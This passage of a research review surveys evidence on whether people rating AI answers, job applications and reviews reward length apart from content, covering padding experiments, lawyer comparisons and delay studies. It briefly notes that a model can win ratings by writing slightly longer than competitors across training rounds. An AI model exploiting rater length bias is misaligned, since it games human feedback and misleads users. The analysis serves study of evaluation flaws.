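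Experienced employers discounted tailoring more. Among those who had hired someone on the site in the three months before the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, compared with 28.5% among the rest. Few employers on the site hire repeatedly, so Cui and colleagues are cautious about concluding that the experienced ones had learned from disappointing hires. They may instead have known what applications used to look like. Employers without that knowledge also adjusted, perhaps because they had heard about ChatGPT or noticed how many polished applications they were getting.

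Employers turned partly to work histories. The link between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which summarizes a worker's past reviews, grew by 22%, though the link with offers did not change detectably. Reputation is harder to fake than a proposal, but it does little to help newcomers, and about 71% of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's early data had never won a job on the site. If visible facts account for as little of the variation in ability as Galdin and Silbert's model estimates, reputation is also a poor replacement for the information employers used to get from proposals.

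Cui and colleagues found no change in wages, the share of jobs filled, or the share completed. Employers could still have hired different people, as they did in Galdin and Silbert's simulation while filling almost as many jobs.

Some employers may look for evidence that AI can't easily supply. In Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. Employers could also use live conversations and tests for more valuable jobs. All of these take more time than reading a paragraph, and Galdin says employers on Freelancer.com receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

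### Checking readers' guesses against the facts

Neither study of Freelancer.com had a direct measure of expertise. Cowgill and colleagues got one by recruiting 343 people online in 2023, each with experience in one of two fields. Job candidates knew either data science or management consulting, and entrepreneurs knew either retail or education. Each person wrote one pitch in the field they knew and another in the field they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it.

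Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience judged eight pitches each. They estimated the chance that each writer was an expert, knowing which pitches had involved ChatGPT. Their screening errors were 4% to 9% larger for those pitches.

The loss in accuracy was small. Judges' average squared error rose from 0.30 to 0.31 when pitches were written with ChatGPT, a difference that could easily be chance. The clearer results come from taking logarithms of the errors, which gives more weight to changes among small errors. ChatGPT seems mainly to have made judges less sure. They were confidently right about 22% of pitches written without it and 19% of those written with it, while the share they were confidently wrong about went from 17% to 16%.

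The judges were also not very accurate to begin with. Their average squared error was above 0.25, the score they would have got by ignoring the pitches and answering 50% every time. Over the whole experiment, they gave real experts a 47% chance of being experts, on average, and everyone else 43%.

The judges also said they would pay 6% to 9% more (about $2 on top of $37) for better evidence when the writer had used ChatGPT. The evidence was a background check for job candidates and market research for entrepreneurs.

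The average result combines opposite effects in two groups of countries. Among writers from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped non-experts more than experts, and the judges' squared errors grew by roughly a sixth on the logarithmic measure. It helped experts more among writers from other countries, and the errors shrank by about as much. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts with limited English still know their field's vocabulary and can use it to guide ChatGPT. Consistent with this, these experts' pitches changed more than non-experts' once they could use ChatGPT.

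This is the best evidence so far that making writing easier can improve screening, but it isn't conclusive. A second measure, how unsure the judges were, did not clearly differ between the two groups of writers.

### What recruiters do when they know

*Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) studied full cover letters rather than abbreviated pitches or ninety-second proposals. In a contest, 137 students at two Dutch universities had an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at one of four large companies. Only some could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies graded the letters without knowing that some students could use it.

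ChatGPT raised the letters' grades by 0.22 standard deviations, and the weakest letters improved most. It had no detectable effect on the writer's chance of an interview. ChatGPT mainly improved the openings and closings, but interview decisions depended more on clarity and on how well students explained their motivation. Neither clearly improved, although many students had asked ChatGPT for help explaining their motivation. Letters written with ChatGPT had over a third fewer language errors but used longer words, which may be why recruiters didn't find them clearer.

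Abbas Nejad and colleagues then showed a selection of the letters to 401 other recruiters. One group heard nothing about AI, another heard that ChatGPT had helped with some of the letters, and a third learned which ones. Recruiters in the second group tried to pick out the AI-assisted letters and were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

Recruiters who were told exactly which letters involved ChatGPT didn't mark those letters down. They graded the best unaided letters higher, and were more willing to interview their writers, than recruiters who were told only that some letters involved ChatGPT. Much of that gap came from suspicion. Recruiters given only the general warning graded the good unaided letters somewhat lower than recruiters who were told nothing, and identifying the unaided letters mostly reversed that drop. Only two of the best letters were unaided, so the comparison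 rests on very few letters.

Still, recruiters judged the same text differently depending on what they knew about how it was written, which suggests they cared about more than the text itself.

### From employers to raters

None of these studies tested length as a signal. Proposals written with Freelancer.com's AI tool were 74% longer than the average before ChatGPT, but the signal that had predicted good work was tailoring. Cui and colleagues chose a measure of tailoring that word count barely affects.

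Even before ChatGPT, length may have been a weaker signal than tailoring, because a freelancer can paste the same long proposal into a hundred applications but must read each job post to tailor one. Galdin and Silbert scored tailoring separately from reusable qualities such as clear English. Before ChatGPT, one standard deviation more tailoring was worth as much as a $27 lower bid, compared with about $7 for the reusable qualities. Length is reusable too, so these results only indirectly support the premise that it once correlated with effort or competence.

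People don't always write more when writing becomes easier. In the Dutch contest, letters averaged about 430 words whether or not the student had ChatGPT. Most people know roughly how long a cover letter should be, but no similar convention exists for a language model's answer to a question.

Employers also learn how good their hires are, while raters usually move on to the next pair without learning whether the answer they chose was right or useful to anyone. But employers may not need bad hires of their own to lose trust in applications, since employers on Freelancer.com adjusted within a month, including those with no recent hires. Raters of model answers could likewise discount length without this feedback, because they generally know that a machine wrote what they are reading.

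In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, judges knew when a writer had used ChatGPT and took this into account when judging the writer. On average, they gave writers a 45% chance of being experts, with or without ChatGPT. But they rated the pitches themselves 4% to 6% higher when ChatGPT had been used. A rater comparing two model answers is usually judging the text and not its writer, so knowing that the text took no effort may have little effect on which answer the rater chooses.

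## Whether human raters reward length apart from content

Raters who choose longer answers may simply want the extra facts, reasons and warnings that such answers often contain.

### Why a correlation can't settle it

Suppose the longer answer is also the more useful one in 60 of 100 pairs. A rater who always picks the more useful answer picks the longer one 60 times. A second rater can't judge usefulness but favors longer answers, and also picks the longer one 60 times. A record of lengths and choices wouldn't distinguish the two raters, but padding the shorter answer in every pair until it became the longer one would. The first rater would still pick the padded answer 40 times, while the second would now pick it 60 times.

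Most of the evidence on length is ambiguous. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of model answers to clinical cases, found that the answers that won paired comparisons were systematically longer and tended to score lower on safety. The longer answers could still have been better in some other way, such as clarity. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length carried more weight in people's ratings of model answers than any other feature, although a survey of their priorities had never mentioned it. Part of this preference may be an ordinary taste for detail. About 24% of the participants had asked a model for a longer or more detailed answer, compared with 7% who had asked for a shorter one, and those who more often asked for brevity gave length less weight.

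Researchers can try to control for content statistically, as some do when they correct public votes on models for length, but any content their measures miss gets attributed to length. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) analyzed English essays that German and Swiss students in their last years of school wrote in half an hour. Trained raters from ETS, the organization behind the TOEFL English test, scored them. The students' proficiency in English, together with background facts such as gender, explained 38% of the variation in scores, and adding word count raised this to 62%. The extra 24 percentage points might be length bias, but they might also reflect well-developed arguments, which take more words. The proficiency measure combined school grades, reading and listening tests, and the students' opinion of their own writing, none of which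 directly shows how well a student develops an argument.

The same data fairly directly support the premise that length went with competence among human writers. Proficiency and word count correlated at 0.36, an informativeness of about 0.13. The correlation doesn't use the essay scores, so ETS raters favoring length can't have produced it. But it is modest, and it comes from students writing in a foreign language under a time limit, for whom filling the page is itself an achievement.

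### Padding a peer review

The cleanest test is to add words that say nothing new and see whether the ratings change. For *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took one peer review from each of ten papers at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, and wrote a longer version by hand. The originals averaged 268 words and the padded versions 755.

Goldberg and colleagues padded reviews by opening each box of the review form with a sentence restating its heading, repeating the summary in other boxes, spelling out the multiple-choice ratings in words, and copying in material from the reviewed paper's abstract. One padded review starts, "Let me begin my review by providing some context and a summary". Where the original listed "Training efficiency" as a weakness, the padded version has "The second con in my opinion is regarding the training efficiency".

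The 458 evaluators had all reviewed other papers for the conference or overseen other reviews, and none had seen the ten papers in this trial. Each was randomly assigned either the original or the padded version of a review and saw only that version. They had access to the paper but didn't know that the trial concerned length. On a scale from 1 to 7, the original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29.

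| What evaluators rated | Scale | Increase from padding | Chance that the padded version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 1 to 7 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Coverage of what a review should cover | −2 to 2 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Constructiveness | −2 to 2 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Support for its judgments | −2 to 2 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Understanding of the paper | −2 to 2 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The last column compares scores from two evaluators of the same review, one who read the original and one who read the padded version. Ties count as half, so the value would be 0.5 if padding made no difference.

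An increase of 0.56 points is moderate. In another part of the project, authors scored reviews that recommended accepting their paper 1.4 points higher than comparable reviews that recommended rejecting it. Nearly tripling a review's length therefore raised its score about 40% as much as recommending acceptance instead of rejection.

The padding was mostly empty, but the evaluation form favored it in some ways. The form's example for the lowest overall score was "a short and dismissive review", which may have made evaluators think about length. It defined coverage partly as commenting on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and the padded versions spelled out the reviewers' ratings on those points. An evaluator who applied the definition literally could have given credit for that. The form also counted politeness as part of constructiveness, and padding such as "in my opinion"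 softens a criticism. These details could explain some of the increase in coverage and constructiveness, but not why evaluators found the judgments better supported, since the padding contained no new evidence.

The trial is the strongest evidence that people reward length apart from content, because the versions were assigned at random and the extra words added almost nothing of value. The evaluators were also experts who could check what they were reading. But they were volunteers, their scores had no consequences, and ten reviews is a small sample. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that a review's length may be either a "cheap (spurious) signal" or a genuine one. The trial doesn't show whether evaluators took the extra words as a sign of effort. Scores for understanding, the criterion closest to the reviewer's competence, rose least.

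### Making the weaker answer longer

Raters of language models usually see two answers side by side, both on topic and fairly well written. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested practicing lawyers under these conditions in *JudgmentBench*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal documents for 30 realistic tasks, such as summarizing a statute for a client or drafting questions for jurors. Its instructions asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on qualities such as depth, precision and completeness. In 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers preferred the document requested at the higher level 66.9% of the time.

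That result is weak evidence of good judgment, because the better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. A lawyer who picked the longer document without reading either would have scored 99.3%.

Twelve of the lawyers therefore judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent document in each pair stayed the same, but the model wrote a new version of the weaker one, at the same quality setting and long enough to reverse the length gap. If the excellent document had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version's target was 1,800. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

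| Comparison | Pairs | Excellent document wins when longer | Excellent document wins when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

In other words, the longer document won in both rounds: 70.3% of the time when it was supposed to be better, and 56.3% when it was supposed to be worse. To estimate how much of this came from length, Yang and colleagues assume that the excellent document's advantage has two parts, L for length and Q for everything else, and that making it the shorter document reverses L and leaves Q alone. In percentage points,

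before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting one line from the other gives 2L = 26.6, so L is 13.3. Adding them gives 2Q = 14.0, so Q is 7.0. Length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage, and between two documents of equal length, the excellent one would win 57% of the time. With only 12 lawyers, the margins of error are wide, from 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and 0.7 to 13.2 for Q.

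The assumption that Q stays the same is doubtful. Yang and colleagues had the model write a new, longer version of the weaker document instead of padding the old one, as Goldberg and colleagues would have. A model with 800 more words to fill may well use some of them for another exception or an argument it had missed, which would narrow the real difference in quality. If the difference narrows by S, the second line becomes 50 + Q − S − L = 43.7, which makes L equal to 13.3 − S/2 and Q equal to 7.0 + S/2.

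| Change in the weaker document | S | L | Excellent document's remaining advantage in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra words made it worse | −10 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
| No change in quality | 0 | 13.3 | 7.0 |
| Extra words made it somewhat better | 10 | 8.3 | 2.0 |
| Extra words made it just as good | 14 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Length has no effect of its own | 26.6 | 0 | −6.3 |

Even if the extra words made the weaker document as good as the excellent one, the excellent one should have won 50% of the time. It won 43.7%, so length would still account for 6.3 points. Substance could explain the whole drop only if the longer "intermediate" and "good" documents were better on average than the excellent ones. That is possible, because the labels only record what the model was told to write. An experienced attorney checked the approach, and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, preferred the higher of two adjacent levels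 about two thirds of the time, but length may have influenced GPT-5.4 too. Also, with so few lawyers, a win rate of 43.7% may not be reliably below 50%.

In another part of the study, some lawyers scored documents one at a time against a checklist that legal experts had written for the task. The higher-level document, again nearly always the longer one, scored higher only 54.2% of the time, with ties counting as half. On about three quarters of the individual checklist items, documents from different levels earned the same points. The longer documents therefore rarely added anything the experts had put on the checklist. The extra words could have been filler, or they could have added nuance and persuasive force, which lawyers value and find hard to itemize. Yang and colleagues take the latter possibility seriously.

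The short reading times make it more plausible that the lawyers rewarded filler, or at least that they skimmed. Half of the original pairs differed by roughly 600 words or more, yet the median comparison took 1.9 minutes, enough to read perhaps 450 words at an ordinary speed. Each lawyer compared the same three documents in three pairs, which spread the reading over several comparisons, but the total time still seems short for close reading. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may have saved time partly by favoring longer documents.

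The size of the gap in length made surprisingly little difference. In the original comparisons, lawyers preferred the better and longer document 64.0% of the time when the gap was under about 340 words and 65.7% when it was over 960. Perhaps they noticed which document was longer but paid little attention to how much longer. If raters generally behave this way, a model gains by writing slightly more than its competitor, and it can gain the same way again in the next round of training.

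### Longer explanations and belief in the answer

A preference for length is more worrying if people also trust longer answers more. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured trust by having participants read a question and a model's answer, then estimate the probability that the answer was correct.

In the experiment on length, 179 people each judged answers to 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions. The models wrote answers at three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Each length came with three levels of confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", making nine styles in all. Each question appeared in all nine styles, shown to different people, so differences in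 question difficulty couldn't distort the comparison.

People believed longer explanations more. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations differed in their effect as if they didn't. For short explanations compared with none, the ratio was over 100. People also believed explanations more when the stated confidence was higher.

Longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured how likely people were to rate a correct answer as more probably right than an incorrect one, where guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the evidence moderately favors no difference. The models' internal confidence, which participants couldn't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure.

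These explanations gave reasons rather than padding, so a person who found the longer ones more convincing wasn't simply counting words. But an answer was equally likely to be right whatever the length of its explanation, and the reasons didn't help anyone tell which answers were right. The increase in belief was therefore unjustified. A test that used pure filler would miss this kind of length bias.

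The setup made it hard for explanations to be useful. Each model chose its answer first and then wrote an explanation supporting it, even when the answer was wrong. The models, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are now old, and they answered many of these questions wrong. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they overruled a model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. A reader who knows the field might be able to find a newer model's mistakes by reading its longer explanation.

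In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a first look with GPT-5 at whether human raters reward length apart from content. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers to reasoning problems. Seven of the answers had sound reasoning but a false conclusion, a contradiction that anyone who followed the steps could have noticed.

| Length of answer | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong |
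|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 75% |
| Medium | 81% | 46% |
| Long | 80% | 69% |

People couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when the answers were short, did fairly well with medium ones, and did poorly again with long ones. This pattern is plausible, since readers need some reasoning to check but can lose track of too much, but the evidence for it is weak. Every answer had 150 words or fewer, so even the "long" ones were fairly short. The researchers sorted existing answers by length instead of writing each one at several lengths, and there were only seven wrong answers, which left two or three in each length group. The differences between groups may simply reflect how hard those few problems were.

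### When raters prefer the shorter text

In some experiments, human raters prefer the shorter text. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares models. They had GPT-4o lengthen an answer to each question and "change nothing else", then shorten the result. Three crowd workers compared each longer version with its shortened one. Both were rewrites, so any damage from rewriting would affect both. Raters preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of the 89 pairs with a clear majority.

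Some of the workers who voted for the shorter version were probably reacting to the longer one's style rather than its length. In one example, a ten-word sentence says that exercise is good for the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version takes 41 words, and stronger muscles become "muscular fortification through resistance training". It adds a little information, such as exercising for half an hour a day, but it is much worse to read.

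In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) showed 30 people a photograph with two descriptions of similar length. One combined details from several human captions, and the other padded a single caption without adding information. For a picture of three girls playing a video game, the detailed version mentions the console and its steering wheels, while the padded one begins "In the current situation, there are a total of three girls". People clearly preferred the detailed descriptions. This shows that readers notice content when lengths are similar, but not that they would ignore length if the content were equal.

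Data from Kapur and colleagues also suggest why length might mislead readers of model output in particular. They measured how well each description identified its photograph among 5,000. Longer human captions were slightly more specific, but longer descriptions that GPT-4o mini wrote freely were not. Telling the model to be as concise as possible made its descriptions both shorter and more specific. A reader who had learned from human captions that more words mean more information would be wrong about the model's descriptions.

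Fleckenstein and colleagues found that 84 student teachers preferred shorter texts. Each teacher graded nine essays, chosen so that short, medium and long essays had the same scores from the ETS raters. Among weak essays, the teachers' average grade fell from 2.33 for short ones to 1.49 for long ones. Among strong essays, it fell only from 3.95 to 3.76. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that foreign-language teachers look for mistakes, and that weak writers make more of them when they write more.

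If so, length hurt worse writers more, and the same pattern in language models would count against the premise that length has almost no downside for them, whatever the quality. But there is another explanation. If the ETS raters gave extra credit for length, then a short essay with a score of 2 must have been better in other ways than a long essay with a 2, so the teachers may have graded the essays correctly, with no bias against length.

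The experts in these studies (machine-learning reviewers and lawyers) favored length, while the non-experts (crowd workers and student teachers) did not. Fleckenstein and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which experienced graders' scores followed essay length slightly more closely than novices' did. Experts may have learned that thorough work in their field is long. A lawyer who expects good advice to cover unusual cases has reason to distrust a short memo, and would find that habit hard to drop when a model writes the memo.

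The task seems to matter more. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed raters two versions of a short answer that differed only in padding, which made the padding obvious. They also required a written reason for each choice and paid for about four minutes per comparison, twice as long as the lawyers typically spent on much longer documents. Kapur and colleagues' participants could check every detail against the photograph. The NeurIPS evaluators never saw the unpadded version. The lawyers saw both documents, but these differed throughout, so they would have had to read carefully to find out whether the extra words added anything useful. None of these experiments varied such conditions one at a time, so we can only guess how much each contributes.

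One experiment comes close to isolating the effect of reading time. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had people rate the same pairs of model answers on a scale from 1 to 100. About half read the answers, while the others heard a synthetic voice read them aloud and had to play each answer to the end before rating it. Both groups rated longer answers higher, but the same increase in length was associated with a rise of 4.9 points among readers and 3.5 among listeners. The researchers didn't alter the answers' length, so neither figure alone separates the effect of length from that of content. The difference between the figures is more informative, because both groups rated the same content and people were randomly assigned to read or listen. That difference is only just statistically significant by the usual test, and listening differs from reading in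 other ways, such as the demands it makes on memory. Still, it fits the idea that length appeals most to people who don't have to go through the whole answer.

Most raters who supply preference data are in the same position as the lawyers. They compare answers that one or more models wrote separately, on questions where the facts may be hard to check, and they can skim. They rarely see a pair in which one answer is the other with filler added.

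## Whether raters read length as effort or competence

A lawyer who prefers the longer of two memos may think that more work went into it, that it is likely to have missed less, or that its writer knows the field better. The lawyer may also be in a hurry and pick the one that looks fuller. Only some of these reasons fit the premise that raters use length as evidence of effort or competence.

### Four reasons to prefer the longer answer

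The effort explanation requires a rater to believe both that the longer answer took more work and that more work makes a better answer. Either belief can be missing. A rater may know that a model writes 800 words as easily as 80, or may think that a good answer to an easy question shouldn't take much work.

The other explanations don't involve effort at all, and they make different predictions.

| Why the rater prefers the longer answer | What should weaken the preference | Which ratings length should raise most |
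|---|---|---|
| It seems to have taken more work | Learning that the extra words took no work | Care and effort |
| It is likelier to contain what the reader needs | Seeing a list of the points each answer covers | Completeness |
| Its writer seems to know more | Learning how often each writer is right | Accuracy and expertise |
| The rater is in a hurry, and longer looks better | More time, or a personal stake in the answer | All of them, by similar amounts |

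Only the explanations based on effort and knowledge support the premise that length signals a hidden trait of the writer. A rater who expects a longer response to have better coverage is guessing about the text, which they could check by reading it. A hurried rater may favor length out of habit, with no belief about the writer, although the habit could have started as a belief about effort when people did the writing.

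Padding raised the peer reviews' scores for coverage more than their scores for understanding, which suggests that raters read length as a sign of coverage more than of knowledge. The lawyers' short reading times suggest that they were hurrying. Neither experiment measured perceived effort.

### When people hear how long the work took

The effort heuristic is judging how good something is by how much work seems to have gone into it. *The Effort Heuristic* (Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues, 2004) tested this by varying only how long people heard a work had taken. Readers rated a poem higher, and thought a magazine would pay more for it, if they heard that the poet had spent 18 hours on it rather than 4. In another experiment, everyone saw the same two paintings, but half heard that one took 4 hours and the other 26, and the rest heard the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting had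 supposedly taken longer, and self-described art experts relied on the hours as much as everyone else.

A third experiment used pictures of medieval arms and armor. People rated a piece more highly when they were told the smith had spent 110 hours on it rather than 15, and the difference was larger when the picture was blurry. People seem to judge by effort more when they can't see quality clearly. A rater who can't easily check an answer is in much the same position.

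The link between perceived effort and judged quality is less certain than these results suggest. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the experiments with the poem and the paintings. The result for the paintings replicated, but the one for the poem did not among workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. A revised attempt on Prolific, another recruitment site, gave mixed results. This weakens an argument about written answers, because the poem is the only one of these objects made of words.

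The results may differ because people who judged the paintings were told two completion times, while each reader of the poem was told only one and may not have known whether 18 hours is long for a poem. If so, effort could matter more to raters who compare two answers than the poem results suggest. But knowing both times also makes it easier to guess what the researcher is looking for.

People can also take hard work as a sign of less talent. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, gave some participants the idea that good art takes effort and others the idea that it takes talent. In a second experiment, they changed only the order of the questions, asking first about either the quality of the work or the talent of the artist. Participants drew different conclusions from the effort depending on which idea they had in mind. Inferring less talent from more effort makes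 some sense, because if both contribute to a work, then for any given quality, more hours imply less talent.

A long answer can suggest effort without suggesting competence, though the premise about raters mentions the two together. Someone who writes 600 words on how to boil an egg has put in effort, but a reader might wonder how much experience they have with it. Length could therefore help an answer with one rater and hurt it with another, even if both read it as effort.

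### Nine weak arguments

Persuasion research is more directly relevant to length, because it varies how much people read. In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, Petty and Cacioppo (1984) gave students three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak, for requiring a comprehensive exam before graduation. Some students believed the exam might begin soon enough to affect them, while others believed it was ten years away.

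Students who would never take the exam agreed more after nine arguments than after three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Students who might have to take it found nine strong arguments more convincing than three, but nine weak ones less convincing than three.

We would expect this if people count arguments when they have little reason to read them closely. The experiment doesn't rule out a belief about effort, which could also fade once people start reading, but the result can be explained without assuming that the students thought about the author. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) similarly found that longer messages were more persuasive to people who could recall little about the topic, but not to people who could recall more. Psychologists call the underlying rule of thumb "length implies strength", where "strength" refers to the strength of the case rather than the effort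 put into it.

Most people paid to rate model answers resemble the students who would never sit the exam, because they are judging answers to someone else's questions and won't have to act on them. The crowd workers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also had no personal stake, but they had to write a reason for each choice and mostly preferred the shorter text. This is consistent with the student results if giving reasons made the workers think more carefully. However, the students were judging whether they agreed with a proposal, not rating an answer, and nine arguments contain more content than three even when they are bad.

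### Whether a machine can seem to try

It seems doubtful that raters infer effort from the length of a language model's response, because most users know that software writes quickly. People do tend to assume that machines work less. In *Humans versus AI*, people rated artworks labeled "human-created" as taking more effort and time than artworks labeled "AI-created".

People can see effort in a text even when they know a machine wrote it. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked participants to imagine situations such as visiting their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. Participants chose whether to receive a sympathetic reply from a person or from ChatGPT, and always got one from the source they chose. They chose people more often but rated ChatGPT's replies as better and as showing more effort.

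The participants may have been judging the human writers fairly. In the first two experiments, five student research assistants each wrote 40 replies, and they probably didn't try equally hard on all of them. Either way, the participants inferred effort from the text despite what they knew about its source. Wenger and colleagues didn't vary the length of the replies independently, so the apparent effort could have come from length, from details that fit the situation, or from a warmer tone.

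People may also value machine effort when someone points it out. In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 70 university students about creative works. They found that signs of effort, such as videos of the process and records of time spent, also improved opinions of AI-made work. The survey is small, and a video of the process gives far more information than a word count.

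In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, people were more satisfied with clinicians' replies to patients when the replies were longer (standardized slope 0.23), but the length of AI replies had no clear relation to satisfaction (0.10). This is consistent with readers taking length as a sign of a busy doctor's effort but giving it less weight when the reply comes from a machine.

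But the evidence is weak. If the two estimates are independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Clinicians' replies also averaged only 254 characters, compared with 1,471 for AI. A 254-character reply probably leaves out something the patient wanted to know, so a longer one would help simply by covering more. And the comparison is evidence about effort only if the readers had some idea which replies came from a machine.

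### What people make of a wait

Most research on machine effort has varied response time but not response length. The results conflict, partly because a wait can mean several things.

Efendić, Van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) found that people judged an algorithm's predictions to be less accurate, and relied on them less, when the algorithm took longer to produce them. People did not lose trust in slow human predictions in this way. According to *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), people in that research took slowness as a sign of effort from both algorithms and humans, but the apparent effort did not raise their opinion of the algorithm's predictions because they thought prediction should be easy for a machine.

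People seem to give a chatbot more credit when it takes longer to respond. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use OpenAI's GPT-4o for three tasks, such as writing a slogan or advising a coworker. The first word of each answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest followed at the same pace for everyone.

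| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtfulness | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| Usefulness | 6.19 | 6.44 | Not clearly different from either |

Waiting 9 seconds raised ratings of thoughtfulness by about a third of a standard deviation. The delay had no detectable effect on five of the seven qualities Tan and colleagues asked about, including trust. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, while 45% said it made little or no difference to them. So some users infer effort from a wait, though most of those who noticed it did not mention doing so.

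That inference has some basis, because some models now spend extra time reasoning before they answer, and the extra computation can improve the result. A 20-second pause might mean that the user has reached such a model. The length of the answer is a much poorer guide to how much reasoning came before it.

Many chatbots also display some of their "thinking". In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people described a habit or a troubling situation to a chatbot. Some first saw a five-second panel in which the chatbot promised either emotional support or expert guidance, while others saw no panel. The chatbot followed the same instructions for giving advice in every group.

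The panel's effect depended on its message. Scores for understanding and trust were 72 out of 100 with a promise of expertise and 62 with no panel. A promise of emotional support raised empathy scores from 46 to 56 and made the chatbot seem warmer. Neither message clearly changed ratings of competence, which is evidence against the idea that extra text makes a machine seem more capable. Adding the panel is more like lengthening a response than adding a delay alone is, because the panel added a sentence or two of text but no advice.

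Cox and colleagues did not ask participants to rate effort, but participants brought it up in their comments. One who saw the promise of expertise felt that the chatbot "was working for me to solve my problem", and one who saw no panel complained of "minimal effort". Another, who saw a panel, was disappointed by basic advice because "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". If long answers work the same way, padding may lower the ratings given by readers who finish an answer and find little in it.

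The largest study of delivery used votes from compar:IA, a site run by the French Ministry of Culture where visitors ask two unnamed models the same question. From March 2026, if a model had already answered a visitor's question, the site chose at random between generating a new answer and replaying a stored one. New answers appeared as the model wrote them, typically over about four seconds, while replays usually appeared in full in a fraction of a second.

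Chen and colleagues found 265 stored texts that had received decisive votes both when they appeared gradually and when they appeared all at once. These texts won 57% of the time when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters were also 23 percentage points less likely to call a text complete when it appeared at once, and 12 points more likely to call it superficial.

The answer's wording hadn't changed, so these complaints about completeness can't have come from what it covered. This weakens the argument that evaluators in the peer-review trial were responding to coverage. They may have formed a good impression for some other reason and expressed it through whatever scales the form offered.

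Readers might rate an answer higher when it appears gradually because it looks like the product of work. Buell and Norton (2011) called a similar effect the labor illusion. In their experiments, people valued a travel website more when it showed its search while they waited than when it returned the same results immediately, regardless of how many sites it had really searched. But gradual text may also be easier to follow than a sudden block, and the French votes are consistent with both explanations.

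*Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, 2025) offers some evidence that ease of reading raises ratings. In the study, 297 people saw text from an AI writing tool appear at several speeds. They rated its quality highest at 600 words a minute, slightly faster than most people read, and found that speed the most comfortable. If apparent effort drove the ratings, text that appeared at 160 words a minute, close to human typing speed, should have scored at least as well.

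Chen and colleagues also examined answers that appeared gradually but took longer than usual because the model's provider was busy. The delay had no detectable benefit. Their estimate for the effect of doubling the wait ranges from a loss of 5.4 percentage points in the chance of winning to a gain of 1.4. On the same site, an answer twice as long as its rival won about 10 points more often, though that figure includes any benefit from the added content. Still, if voters favored long answers because they seemed to have taken more time, we would expect a longer wait alone to help. Irritation at waiting may have offset some of that benefit, and visitors could have blamed the delay on a bad connection.

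These experiments show that some people credit a machine with effort when they see it pause or watch it write. A rater who opens two finished answers side by side sees no delay, and the experiments can't show that people infer effort from a word count.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

We found no study that tests whether perceived effort explains the link between an answer's length and its rating, but researchers have studied its role in related questions. Burgmer, Forstmann and Stavrova (2019) ran seven studies on why people think that someone who carries out an idea deserves more than the person who had it, and identified perceived effort as a central reason. *Human-made vs. AI-generated* examines whether perceived effort explains how labels on online content affect what users do with it.

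Comparisons of human and AI replies can't show whether raters read length as effort or competence, because the replies differ in too many other ways. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, people preferred an AI's reply to a health question over a human's, but the AI's reply was much longer and more elaborately structured. The ratings differed most on whether the length was appropriate.

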